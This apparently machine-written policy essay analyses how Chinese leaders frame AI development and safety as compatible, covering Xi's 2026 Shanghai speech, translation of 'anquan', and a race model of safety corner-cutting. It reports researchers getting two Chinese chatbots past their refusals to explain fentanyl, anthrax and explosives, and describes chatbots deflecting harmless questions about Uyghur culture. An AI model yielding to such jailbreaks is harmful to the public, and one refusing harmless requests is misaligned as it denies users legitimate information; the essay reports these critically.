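# Development and safety in AI policy: China's refusal to treat them as alternatives, and the record behind the dispute

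## The claim that the West chooses safety and others choose development

Governments that make policy for artificial intelligence (AI) usually name two goals, development and safety. In Chinese policy language, development means economic and technological growth, including the building and wide use of AI. Safety, in ordinary English, means keeping AI systems from doing harm. A common account of AI politics holds that Western states put safety first, while China and much of the Global South (developing countries as a group) put development first, along with deployment, meaning the use of AI in products, firms and public services.

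China's leaders reject this account. The Chinese Communist Party's formula, 统筹发展和安全 ("coordinating development and security"), calls for the state to plan and pursue both goals together. In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping, the president and party leader, asked for "both speed and stability". The state news agency Xinhua published the speech in English as *Full text* (2026). The last word of the formula, 安全 (*anquan*), means both "safety" and "security", and much of the dispute depends on this double meaning.

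### The claim at its strongest

The claim is stronger when it is based on institutions rather than national character, and the Lowy Institute, an Australian foreign-policy think tank, has published a version of this kind. It starts from how governments first described AI. In 2022 the White House issued its AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding document about the ways automated systems might infringe people's rights. Two years later the European Parliament passed the AI Act, which addressed the same concern by setting conditions for entering the European market. China's cabinet, in its founding AI strategy of 2017, instead set out to "accelerate the deep integration of AI with the economy, society and national defence".

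According to this argument, a government that describes AI as a threat hands authority to regulators, and a country like Australia has several, each with its own mandate. Hospitals and schools wait for instructions, which may conflict or never come. Staff use the tools anyway, unofficially, but nobody expands their use. In China, on this account, describing AI as a national project lets the central government coordinate, and institutions that know what to expect adopt AI faster.

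The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. It comes mostly from conversations with 25 Australian, Chinese and American professionals, in which clinicians and educators said they were unsure what their employers permit. This is evidence of uncertainty in those jobs, but it does not measure adoption, and medicine and schooling are slow to take up most new tools, however a government describes them. The AI Bill of Rights is also an odd place to start, since it was not binding.

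Wu (2025), writing from Shanghai, offers a friendlier version of the claim. *From innovation to deployment*, an essay in the Internet Policy Review, argues that China measures progress by large-scale use. In this account, deployed systems produce data and practical lessons that improve the technology, which makes further deployment worthwhile. Wu compares this with American policy, which stresses innovation, and European policy, which stresses values, and thinks the Chinese approach could suit poorer countries that want affordable systems soon. But Wu also finds that China's promises of inclusion lack working mechanisms, that coastal provinces have pulled ahead of the rest, and that nobody independently verifies the pledges on green computing.

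Other writers accept parts of the claim for different reasons. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di Dongsheng contrasts an American pursuit of "the singularity", the moment when machines surpass people, with a pragmatic Chinese preference for specialised systems that are commercially viable. This contrast does not present the Americans as cautious. An article in The Diplomat (2025) attributes Beijing's push for rapid deployment and open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to run and change, to a shortage of the best chips. Developing countries often worry about access. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) reports a warning from delegates at a Shanghai conference that advanced computing could become concentrated in rich economies.

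Some commentators have reversed the roles, presenting China as the side concerned with safety. Mbachu (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry becomes a battle to export competing tech governance visions*, compared Washington's market-driven approach with Beijing's open-source model, which "aims to be accessible and safe".

### Three claims that travel together

The claim that the West chooses safety usually combines three assertions: that states rank safety and development differently, that the two goals conflict, and that "the West" acts as one. Any of these could be true without the others.

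Countries do seem to rank safety and development differently, but their rankings also change. Qiao-Franco and van Beek (2025), in *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance*, describe industrial growth as a main strand of Chinese AI policy and safety as a secondary one, which supports the common account. They also write that Chinese policy from 2015 to 2018 was mostly about spreading AI, with little concern for risk, and that it grew more cautious from 2019. In April 2025 they expected the emphasis to swing back towards growth, because the economy looked weak and ChatGPT's success had left a sense in China of falling behind. Because the ranking shifts every few years, it is a poor guide to what "China" prefers. Official writing avoids ranking the two. *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), an essay in the party newspaper People's Daily (人民日报), describes being safe and controllable as an increasingly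 important precondition of high-quality development.

Whether safety and development conflict is a separate question from which one a government ranks first. A government faces a trade-off only where getting more of one means accepting less of the other. If people use AI more once they trust it, then some safety rules do not reduce development, and two governments with opposite rankings might pass the same rule.

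The official Chinese case rests on an argument like the one the legal scholar Zou (邹, 2026) makes in *以网络安全法治护航人工智能健康发展*, an article on cybersecurity law. Zou warns that nothing restrains people who fake faces and voices if policy stresses only development, and that useful products such as customer-service bots and office assistants struggle if it stresses only *anquan*. Zou concludes that development is not the opposite of *anquan*. That follows if "opposite" means that every gain for one goal is a loss for the other. But Zou also concedes that rules can slow development, which is a trade-off, at least at the margin. For example, the State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 both listed a draft AI law, but Qiao-Franco and van Beek found that by April 2025 more pressing economic problems had taken priority over it.

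The idea of a single West is the weakest of the three. The American AI Action Plan of 2025 promised to cut "bureaucratic red tape and onerous regulation", as quoted in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*. American Affairs, a policy journal, nearly reverses the common account, arguing that the United States puts up many regulatory obstacles to physical construction but hesitates to regulate algorithms, while China actively regulates them.

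Governments do not always divide along East-West lines either. In September 2026 several heads of American AI companies renewed calls to slow work on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. China's foreign ministry dismissed the idea as "fearmongering", and President Donald Trump called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group. The international AI summits have also changed their agenda since the first one, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, focused on safety.

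### What *anquan* covers

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* distinguishes the two. Safety means preventing harm in general, as in the engineering of aircraft and nuclear plants, while security usually implies an adversary, as at an airport checkpoint. A translator has to pick one English word, often sentence by sentence, and the choice affects what an English reader thinks the document is about.

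English versions of Chinese AI policy documents vary between "safety" and "security". China's national standard for generative AI services, in force since November 2025, has an English title, chosen by its drafters, that includes the words "security requirements". Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, changed "security" to "safety" in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). Their note explains that the drafters were mainly discussing accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse or sabotage. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), a translation of an earlier Chinese white paper, uses "more secure and ethical" in a passage about Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, where most English writers would have put "safe". TC260, the Chinese committee that drafts cybersecurity standards, used both words in the English version of its *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*,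 which has "safety" in its title and "equal emphasis on development and security" among its principles.

*Anquan* also covers more than either English term. With "state" or "national" in front of it, it becomes a legal concept. The National Security Law of 2015 defines state security as a relative absence of threats to the state's power to govern, to sovereignty and territory, to the people's welfare, and to "sustainable economic and social development". *Security*, Jerker Hellström's entry in Decoding China, a dictionary of Chinese political vocabulary, quotes this definition and concludes that state security ultimately means security for the party.

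If the legal definition of security already includes development, an official who says that the two do not conflict is partly right by definition. An essay of September 2026 by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, illustrates this with six kinds of AI risk. 金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a financial news site's summary, lists political security first, then cyberattacks, leaks of secrets, the danger that foreign countries use their lead in AI and controls on technology to hold others back, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare. On this view, a country that falls behind in AI has an *anquan* problem, and the solution is more development.

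At least five kinds of harm fit under the word.

| Harm | Example | Usual English term |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | A medical chatbot gives an answer grossly at odds with basic science | Safety |
| Misuse | Fraudsters copy a face or a voice for a telephone scam | Safety or security |
| Loss of control | An AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot correct it in time | Safety |
| Harm to users | A service exposes personal information | Safety or privacy |
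| Threat to party rule | A chatbot writes text that incites readers to overthrow the socialist system | State security, or regime security |

The generative AI standard lists 31 risks, starting with incitement to subvert state power and overthrow the socialist system. It lists discrimination, infringement of privacy, defamation, stolen trade secrets and inaccurate medical information further down, and a European regulator would recognise most of these. Loss of control is not among the 31, although SCSP notes that the newest Chinese governance framework does recognise it. Given that order, the translators' reason for choosing "safety" is not entirely convincing. CSET itself concluded in a December 2025 overview of such standards that they reflect leaders' concern about output that the party finds objectionable.

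Chatbots show where the meanings differ. The standard's reference test method calls for at least 500 questions that a model must refuse, spread over the political and discriminatory risks. It also calls for at least 500 that the model must *not* refuse, on subjects that include China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. A model therefore cannot pass by refusing every question about politics. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and political language, asked three Chinese models from the summer of 2025 to recommend exchange programmes for preserving the culture of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people of north-western China. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named no programmes and instead described the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures. Alibaba's model named some and praised official work.

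A set of sample questions that its makers marketed as a supplement to the standard lists Uyghur cultural preservation under "undermining national unity", so a model that deflects the request does well on *anquan*. Deflecting it adds no safety in the usual English sense, because the request carries no risk of an accident and answering it would not help a criminal. The user is also denied harmless information. The test covered only three models and a few questions, and the standard had not yet taken effect, so the example illustrates the rule but cannot show how much of the models' behavior the rule caused. More broadly, SCSP sees the American debate as one between safety and speed, and the main Chinese debate as one between control and speed.

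### Who decides in China

Four institutions recur in that argument. The Politburo, and above all its small Standing Committee, leads the Communist Party and sets the direction that every ministry follows. The State Council is China's cabinet and issues broad national plans for AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, data and AI services, and tends to favour stricter rules. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, helps carry out AI Plus, the national programme to spread AI through industry, public services and daily life.

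SCSP associates the CAC with control and the NDRC with speed, but warns that the camps blur. Qiao-Franco and van Beek add that each ministry's influence rises and falls with the leadership's priorities. The NDRC also does not always favor speed. In spring 2026 it blocked the American company Meta from buying Manus, an AI firm that began in China (Zhang 2026).

### Three questions for each case

Speeches and plans show how a government wants others to understand its priorities. Finding out what those priorities are requires comparing what the government said with what it then did through rules, spending and enforcement, and checking whether it put development or safety first when the two conflicted. This applies to Brussels and Washington as much as to Beijing.

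The question of which goal gave way is the hardest to answer and probably the most useful. A government gives up some safety when it postpones a safety rule to help its companies, and some development, or at least some time, when it keeps a product off the market until it passes a test. If neither goal lost anything, there may have been no conflict, or the rule may only have required what companies were already doing. In Chinese cases, it also matters which kind of *anquan* prevailed. If a regulator holds back a chatbot because of what it writes about Taiwan, development has given way to the party's security, and the chatbot's users are no safer.

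## Xi Jinping's Shanghai speech of July 2026

Xi Jinping gave the fullest public version of China's position on 17 July 2026, when he opened the World AI Conference, an annual trade fair and policy meeting in Shanghai. It was his first in-person speech there. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes that his richest earlier remarks on AI came from Politburo study sessions, which outsiders see only in summary. This time he was also speaking to foreign governments. A day earlier, 29 countries including Pakistan, Russia and Kazakhstan had signed an agreement with China to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, according to Michigan Public's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026).

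### What Xi said

Xi began with questions, including how people should get along with "thinking machines" and how to ensure *anquan* when algorithms help to make decisions. The official English version uses "security" here, while an unofficial translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), uses "safety". He then made four recommendations to all countries: to encourage open source and spread AI through every industry, to keep AI "secure and controllable", to protect the diversity of the world's cultures, and to agree on global rules, with an important role for the United Nations and help for the Global South.

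The official Chinese and English texts of Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) differ in how they describe China's own record. The Chinese text reads 发展和安全并重, meaning that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan*. The English reads "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which omits the claim of equal weight, the distinctive part of the Chinese position. Someone who reads only the English would conclude that China takes safety seriously, which almost any government would say of itself.

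Xi ended the same passage with the image of a 千里马, a horse that can cover a thousand *li*, roughly 500 kilometres, in a day. He wanted this one to gallop "with both speed and stability". Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier, had used a car and its brakes for a similar purpose in January 2025. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that warns of catastrophic risks from AI, quotes an earlier comparison to a horse. Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in July 2023 that regulation should stop AI from becoming "a runaway wild horse". Xi's horse is a prized animal rather than a hazard like Zhang's. Neither image settles much, because even a good horse has to slow down on bad ground, and Xi did not say what China would do if speed and stability conflicted.

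Near the end, Xi came closer to making an argument. In a Chinese sentence built on "the more ... the more", he said that the faster AI advances, the more accurately governments must fix its direction, the more precisely they must judge how strictly to regulate it, and the more promptly they must improve their measures against loss of control (失控). The official English turns this into a plain list of duties, introduced by "With AI advancing at a staggering speed". The Chinese is more interesting because in it the need for safety work grows with the speed of development. That is a reasonable view, but it does not remove the trade-off, because the additional safety work would still require money, staff or time.

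The second recommendation contains most of the detail on risk. Xi asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and told governments to take "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) seriously. He gave no examples. Roughly, the first term means risks that arise inside the technology, such as a model behaving in ways its makers did not intend, and the second means risks that follow from its use, such as job losses. Arcesati thinks the distinction may suggest that Xi worries about flaws in model design.

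After asking governments to do more about risk, Xi ended that recommendation with a complaint, asking them to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI. Both requests use the word *anquan*. They are consistent if he meant that governments should worry more about what AI systems do and less about which country built them, but he did not make that distinction himself. The complaint is also odd given that Chinese law itself defines state security to include sustainable economic and social development.

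### The history of the formula

The idea of coordinating development and security is older than the party's interest in AI. In an explanatory note of 9 November 2013 on the party's decision to deepen reform, Xi called national security and social stability the precondition of reform and development, and argued for a National Security Commission. He applied the idea to the internet on 27 February 2014, at the first meeting of a party group on cyberspace. In the official English version of his remarks, *Build China into a Cyberpower* (2021), he asked officials to "balance security and development" so that the two "proceed in tandem and stimulate each other". He said China needed cybersecurity to safeguard national security and information technology to modernise. He also called healthy online opinion a long-term task and wanted officials to spread "core socialist values" on the internet, so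 political control was part of the policy from the start.

Xi gave the most careful version on 19 April 2016 in his *Speech at the Work Conference for Cybersecurity and Informatization* (2016), which has a section on the relationship between the two goals. Kankanews, a Shanghai news site, quotes this sentence from it: 安全是发展的前提,发展是安全的保障 (security is the precondition of development, and development is the guarantee of security). The two halves of the sentence are not symmetrical, because a country needs security before it can develop at all, while development keeps it secure over time. The speech adds that the two must advance in step.

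In both speeches Xi named security first, as expected in speeches on cybersecurity. Development comes first in the wording that became standard, 统筹发展和安全. Xi's report to the party congress of October 2017 made it a major principle of government, the five-year plan of March 2021 devoted a part to it, and the party's proposals of October 2025 for the 2026–2030 plan included it among six guiding principles. None of these documents is mainly about AI, but they meant that when AI became a priority, officials already had a standard answer to the question of whether to promote a technology or control it.

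The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018. At these sessions an outside expert lectures the leadership and then Xi speaks. The China Media Project stresses the competitive side of his remarks, in which he described AI as a "strategic lever" with a "lead goose effect", after the goose that flies at the front of the flock. But Xi also asked officials to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable, and he used nearly the same phrase in Shanghai. In a 2019 instruction for the national cybersecurity week, he gave "secure and controllable" and "open innovation" equal weight, using the word 并重, which he applied to development and *anquan* seven years later.

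Much of the Shanghai wording on risk comes from the next AI session, on 25 April 2025. Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) reports that Xi told officials to build systems for "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". In July 2026 he repeated this list almost word for word as advice to the world.

The Politburo's study session of 30 January 2026 was about "future industries". In the official summary, translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington (CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo*, 2026), Xi asks officials to coordinate development and security, guard against "related risks", and combine 放得活 with 管得好, roughly giving an industry room to come alive and managing it well. Months later the party journal Qiushi published the speech itself, Xi's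 *Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries* (2026). Unlike the summary, the full Chinese text specifies the risks as technological loss of control (技术失控), ethical failures and the abuse of data. It also includes a call for stronger centralised leadership by the party, which the summary omits. Xi was therefore talking to the Politburo about loss of control more than five months before Shanghai, though about quantum technology, nuclear fusion and brain-computer interfaces as much as AI.

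By the summer, Xi sounded more worried about AI in particular. On 8 July 2026 he told Chinese scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Trivium China's *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), a note from a research firm that follows Chinese policy, describes this as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". Xi had used the same metaphor in 2016, but for technology in general.

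### Why the leaders refuse to choose

Xi's oldest reason is that falling behind is dangerous. In 2016 he traced China's decline to its failure to keep up with the industrial revolution, and he called foreign control of core internet technology the country's "greatest hidden danger". In April 2025 he applied the same thinking to AI and told officials to concentrate on mastering high-end chips and basic software. Chinese leaders state this reason openly, and American export controls have given them good evidence for it, because a country that can neither buy nor make the best chips depends on the goodwill of the countries that make them. But this argument is about China's security against other states, and it gives no reason to expect that a company that releases its models sooner will release safer ones.

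The party has also never treated control as optional. Xi has stated this rule himself, from his 2013 remark on stability to his January 2026 demand for centralised leadership. When he listed online activities for officials to suppress in 2016, he put subversion, religious extremism and separatism before fraud and pornography. In Shanghai he asked only that AI remain "under human control", and analysts connect this with control by the party. Arcesati notes that the Chinese term for "controllable" can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The analysts' inference seems fair for chatbots and other systems that produce speech, which the party could never really have developed first and controlled later, but it is weaker for factory robots.

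American curbs on technology are another reason. Li Qiang, the premier, told the same Shanghai conference in July 2025 that "technological monopolies, controls and blockage" would reserve AI for a few countries and companies, as Dawn's *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025) reported. He also named the shortage of chips and computing power as a bottleneck. Xi's line about "overstretching" continues the complaint. In an Associated Press report, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*, Ng and Chan (2026) interpreted it as a criticism of the American curbs. They are surely right, although Xi named neither the United States nor chips.

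Neither Xi nor Li said in Shanghai that *safety* arguments are a cover for these restrictions. Xi objected to the use of national security, which is the argument the Americans make. Dawn describes Washington's worries about chips as Chinese military systems and the erosion of American dominance. Chinese leaders may still suspect that safety arguments are a cover, and an official who expects talk of AI risk to lead to another export ban has a motive to insist that safety never requires China to slow down. For now, this is a plausible guess about motives.

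Xi presented China's interest in developing countries as solidarity, and warned against "new historical injustice" in AI. He offered them 5,000 training places over five years, AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. A thousand training places a year is not many for the whole developing world, so the training offer probably matters more as a signal than as a way to teach skills.

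Analysts again have to infer the strategic motive. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, thinks that officials in Washington will dismiss Xi's lines about cultural diversity but that they are not his target audience. China's promise to protect others from exclusion probably carries more weight in countries without frontier AI companies, which is most of them. She doubts that Beijing would keep the promise when doing so went against its own interests. Taiwan is building a language model on its own data and in traditional characters, partly to depend less on Chinese models, and she finds it hard to imagine China supporting that. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China sees an opportunity for Beijing to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology while the United States offers few cheap, open alternatives. This audience helps to explain why the formula includes both development and safety.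 A government that hopes to supply poorer countries with AI can hardly tell them to wait until it is safe, or sell it to them while describing it as out of control.

### Whether they deny the trade-off

Li said in his 2025 speech that "how to find a balance between development and security" urgently needed further consensus. The need for a balance implies that the two can compete, so the speech is evidence against the view that China's leaders see no conflict between them.

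Translation accounts for part of the difference between Li's language and the formula. CSIS translates Xi's 统筹 ("coordinate") as "balance", which suggests weighing one thing against another in a way the Chinese word does not. But Chinese writers also use 平衡, the ordinary word for balance. A Fudan University summary of Xi's Shanghai speech describes him as "balancing development and security" and a few lines later calls for giving the two equal weight. Its author seems to have seen no tension between these expressions.

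Xi has made the same concession, more clearly than Li. In 2016 he told officials that there is no absolute security, and that pursuing it regardless of cost would burden the country and might make them lose sight of important things. He also wanted to end a cycle in internet regulation of "chaos once rules are loosened, and death once management stepped in". Officials in that cycle lose one goal by overdoing the other, which means there is a trade-off between them. His request in Shanghai for precise regulation also assumes a trade-off, because precision matters only if a rule can be too strict as well as too lax.

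China's leaders accept that development and safety can conflict, but claim that the state can manage the conflict without ranking them. This is sensible where the rules are clumsy, because a better rule can produce both more safety and more growth. For example, one clear test before release may catch more faults than five overlapping inspections, and cost companies less. A government that still has many such improvements to make can honestly tell its officials to pursue both goals. Once it has made them, further gains in safety start to reduce growth, and the instruction to "coordinate the two" is no longer enough for officials to act on.

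The closest thing to a rule for hard cases is the idea of a minimum level of security. Xi called security a precondition in 2016, and in 2026 he asked governments to strengthen the 安全底线, literally the "bottom line" of security. Both expressions suggest that development may not push security below a minimum, but that officials can pursue growth as long as security stays above it. If that is what he means, the party does rank the two goals, and the ranking depends on how much security the country already has. That would be a defensible policy, but Xi has not said in these speeches what the minimum is for a frontier model, or who outside the party could tell that a company had fallen below it.

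### Rival readings of the speech

Specialists disagree about how much of the Shanghai speech was new and how much of it Beijing means. Arcesati says Xi had not mentioned loss of control as a risk of AI specifically in any known speech before this one. Lower-ranking Chinese officials had already raised it, including Zhang Jun, who told the Security Council in 2023 that countries must ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people keep the ability to press a stop button. Arcesati is unsure that Xi meant alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, used "human control" in a wider sense that includes preserving human judgment and power. If China restricts foreign access to its open-source models, as reports suggest it may, she thinks the motive could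 be fear of misaligned systems or fear of leaking know-how.

Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, finds "a subtle but meaningful posture shift". Lu writes that Chinese leaders used to leave safety for the end of their remarks, and the order of the texts supports this. Risk is the second-to-last subject in the April 2025 summary and part of the last of five points in the January 2026 speech, but it is the second of four in Shanghai. Lu attributes the shift to Chinese models having nearly caught up with American ones. While they lagged, Beijing could regard the dangers of the most capable systems as distant. That became harder the week the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced its powerful Kimi K3 model. Catching up also gives China a commercial reason to sound responsible, and Lu does not claim to know whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. China's requirements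 for the underlying models remain modest.

Schaefer's prediction is the easiest to check. She expects more testing of models' capabilities before release and stricter rules on what Chinese companies may publish, even though Xi repeated his support for open source.

MIRI's memo is the most hopeful of these readings, but it appeared in April 2026, before the speech. Besides Zhang's remarks, it lists Xi's agreement with President Joe Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons, a July 2024 party plenum's call for monitoring AI safety, and warnings of extinction or "existential risks" from the Chinese scientists Yi Zeng and Andrew Yao. The list is good evidence that people near the top of the Chinese system know these arguments, but much weaker evidence about policy. MIRI was collecting favourable statements, and it included Xi's words alongside those of academics, who can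 advise the government but cannot bind it.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project thinks that such lists mistake a shared vocabulary for shared concerns. In July 2025 the project published his reply to researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, who saw Chinese and foreign ideas of AI safety converging. He was also replying to Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us". One piece of evidence for convergence was a safety pledge that 17 Chinese companies signed in December 2024. Colville found that ten of the 17 had also contributed to the national standard for generative AI, in which political risks come first, and he concluded that *anquan* probably had the same meaning in the pledge. His conclusion does not quite follow, because a Chinese company has little choice about helping the regulator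 with censorship, and its engineers may worry about rogue systems as well.

Colville's article of late 2025 makes a better argument, because it concerns harms that Chinese and Western officials would both call unsafe. In about five minutes, the project's researchers got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to explain how to make fentanyl, anthrax and explosives, using a simple trick that had worked on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI had long since closed the loophole, and it shut down the researchers' accounts after a single attempt. The tests were informal, and newer models have since replaced both, but the results are evidence against the idea that close regulation had made Chinese models safe in every sense of *anquan*. Colville also describes Hello Auto, a driverless-car venture a few months old, whose test vehicle ran over two pedestrians in Hunan after a co-founder had called safety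 a priority. A single accident is weak evidence about a national policy, but Colville connects it with a longer record of provincial governments ignoring environmental rules when Beijing wanted growth.

When safety and national strategy conflict, Colville expects "China first, not safety first", and his main example is open-source AI. Publishing a powerful model raises China's standing and speeds up its research, but it also lets anyone download the model without security checks. Colville thought Xi had made it impossible to retreat from open source in November 2025, when he told the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific economies that China would deepen open-source cooperation with the world. Schaefer, writing after the Shanghai speech, expects stricter rules on releases anyway. Which models Chinese companies publish or withhold will eventually show whose prediction was right.

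## Ding Xuexiang's comparison with a car's brakes, January 2025

Xi asked for speed and stability together but did not explain why a country could have both. Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and Politburo Standing Committee member, had offered an explanation eighteen months earlier. On 21 January 2025 he spoke at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland, and then answered a question about AI from Klaus Schwab, the forum's founder. In the official summary, the Chinese Consulate in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), he compares developing AI to driving on an expressway, where a driver who is not sure the brake works will not feel safe pressing the accelerator.

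Ding made the brake comparison in one sentence of an answer, not in his prepared speech, which the foreign ministry published as *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism* (2025). The speech does include the sentence "Security and development complement and reinforce each other", but Ding was talking there about wars and other international crises. Commentators have since drawn a good deal from the brake comparison. Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, took it to mean that "true speed requires control". Tse writes in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* that Chinese leaders see safety as a prerequisite rather than a constraint.

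Ding also promised that China would not "engage in excessive international competition" over AI. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translates the adjective as "unrestrained". Either word leaves China free to compete, and Ding did not say what would count as excessive. He warned that if countries fell into disorderly competition, AI would become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. He wanted the United Nations to lead in writing strong rules, as it had for nuclear safety and biosecurity, which suggests he did not think one country's caution was enough.

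Others in China have since changed the image. In September 2026, days after the head of Anthropic had called for slower progress in AI, Chen Gang, the party secretary of the Guangxi region, told ministers from south-east Asia that governments must learn to use both the accelerator and the brake, the news site ifeng reported. The following week, China Daily's *AI needs a steering wheel more than it needs brakes* (2026) moved further from Ding's image. Ding's version is the most demanding of the three because it makes a working brake a condition of driving fast. Chen asked only for a balance between the pedals, and the China Daily headline gave priority to steering, which does not slow a car.

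### The argument in the image

Ding's comparison can be read as an argument that safeguards increase the total amount of deployment. On this reading, serious failures stop deployment because regulators close the service, customers leave or the company withdraws it, and safeguards make such failures rarer.

The conclusion does not quite follow without a further premise, that safeguards preserve more deployment than they prevent. The comparison makes this premise easy to miss because a car's brakes slow the driver almost not at all until he uses them, whereas a three-month test delays deployment by three months.

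An invented example shows how much depends on the numbers. A company has built an AI service. If it launches at once, the service has a 10% chance of failing permanently at the end of each month. If the company tests it for three months first, the chance falls to 2% a month. The service always runs for its first month, runs for a second with a probability of 0.9 (or 0.98 after testing), for a third with a probability of 0.9² (or 0.98²), and so on. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of months of service.

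| Plan | Expected months of service over 12 months | Expected months of service over 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at once | 1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9¹¹ = (1 − 0.9¹²) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 7.2 | 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.9⁵ = (1 − 0.9⁶) ÷ 0.1 ≈ 4.7 |
| Test for three months, then launch | 1 + 0.98 + … + 0.98⁸ = (1 − 0.98⁹) ÷ 0.02 ≈ 8.3 | 1 + 0.98 + 0.98² ≈ 2.9 |

A company that tests first can expect more months of operation over a year than one that launches at once, but far fewer over six months. At ten months the two plans are nearly equal, with testing ahead by less than a tenth of a month. Over a year, testing is also better only if it brings the monthly risk below about 5.8%. At 8%, the tested service could expect 6.6 months of operation, fewer than if it had launched at once.

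Ding's comparison can also be read with the emphasis on "sure". On this reading, safeguards help because they give people the confidence to adopt AI, whether or not they prevent many failures. That is probably true of hospitals and banks. But a driver who wrongly believes the brakes work will press the accelerator just as hard, so a government that wanted only confidence could get it with a convincing certificate, even if the safeguards didn't work.

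### Where the argument fails

A company that expects to replace its model within six months has little reason to spend three months testing it, unless the lessons carry over to the next model. An official who must show results this year is in a similar position.

The sums also count only months of service, so they leave out harm to anyone else. Suppose that every shutdown follows an accident that injures bystanders. Over six months, the chance of such an accident is about 47% for the company that launches at once and about 6% for the one that tests. Launching at once still gives the company more expected months of service, 4.7 against 2.9, but it puts bystanders at greater risk. A government that cares about them would require the test and give up about 1.7 expected months of service. This may well be the right decision, but it is a trade-off of the kind that the image of brakes seems to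 rule out.

The careful company also has rivals that skip the test. If the three-month delay permanently drove away more than about 14% of its customers, the company would lose its advantage over the full year, despite having a better service. Much of the theoretical literature on AI safety is about this problem.

Finally, the worst outcome in the example is a permanent shutdown, and even then somebody else can launch another service. The argument depends on failures that people survive and can respond to. It applies much less to a failure that nobody can reverse, since there may be no later deployment for the safeguards to protect.

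### A race in which everyone fears the crash

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, sets out the standard model of rivals who cut corners on safety. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and a maximum *µ* equally likely. Each team then chooses its level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

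A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so it does not mind who wins when *e* = 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

Take the case in which no team knows anybody's capability, including its own. All *n* teams choose the same *s*, and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. Now one team considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount ε:

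- Its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*. Winning, instead of watching a rival win, is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* in either case and the team prefers its own success by *e*. The expected gain is ε*se*/*µ*.
- If the team would have won anyway, which has probability 1/*n*, its AI is now more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If that number is above 1, they choose complete safety.

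Ding's argument concerns the expected loss in the second step, since a team that wins with bad brakes crashes its own car. Armstrong and colleagues account for the fear of that loss, and it keeps safety above zero. But the fear shrinks as the number of teams grows, because each team becomes less likely to be the one whose precautions matter.

Their formulas also cover teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. Setting *µ* = 1, so that a team without precautions can make up for the largest possible gap in capability, gives these probabilities of disaster:

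| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

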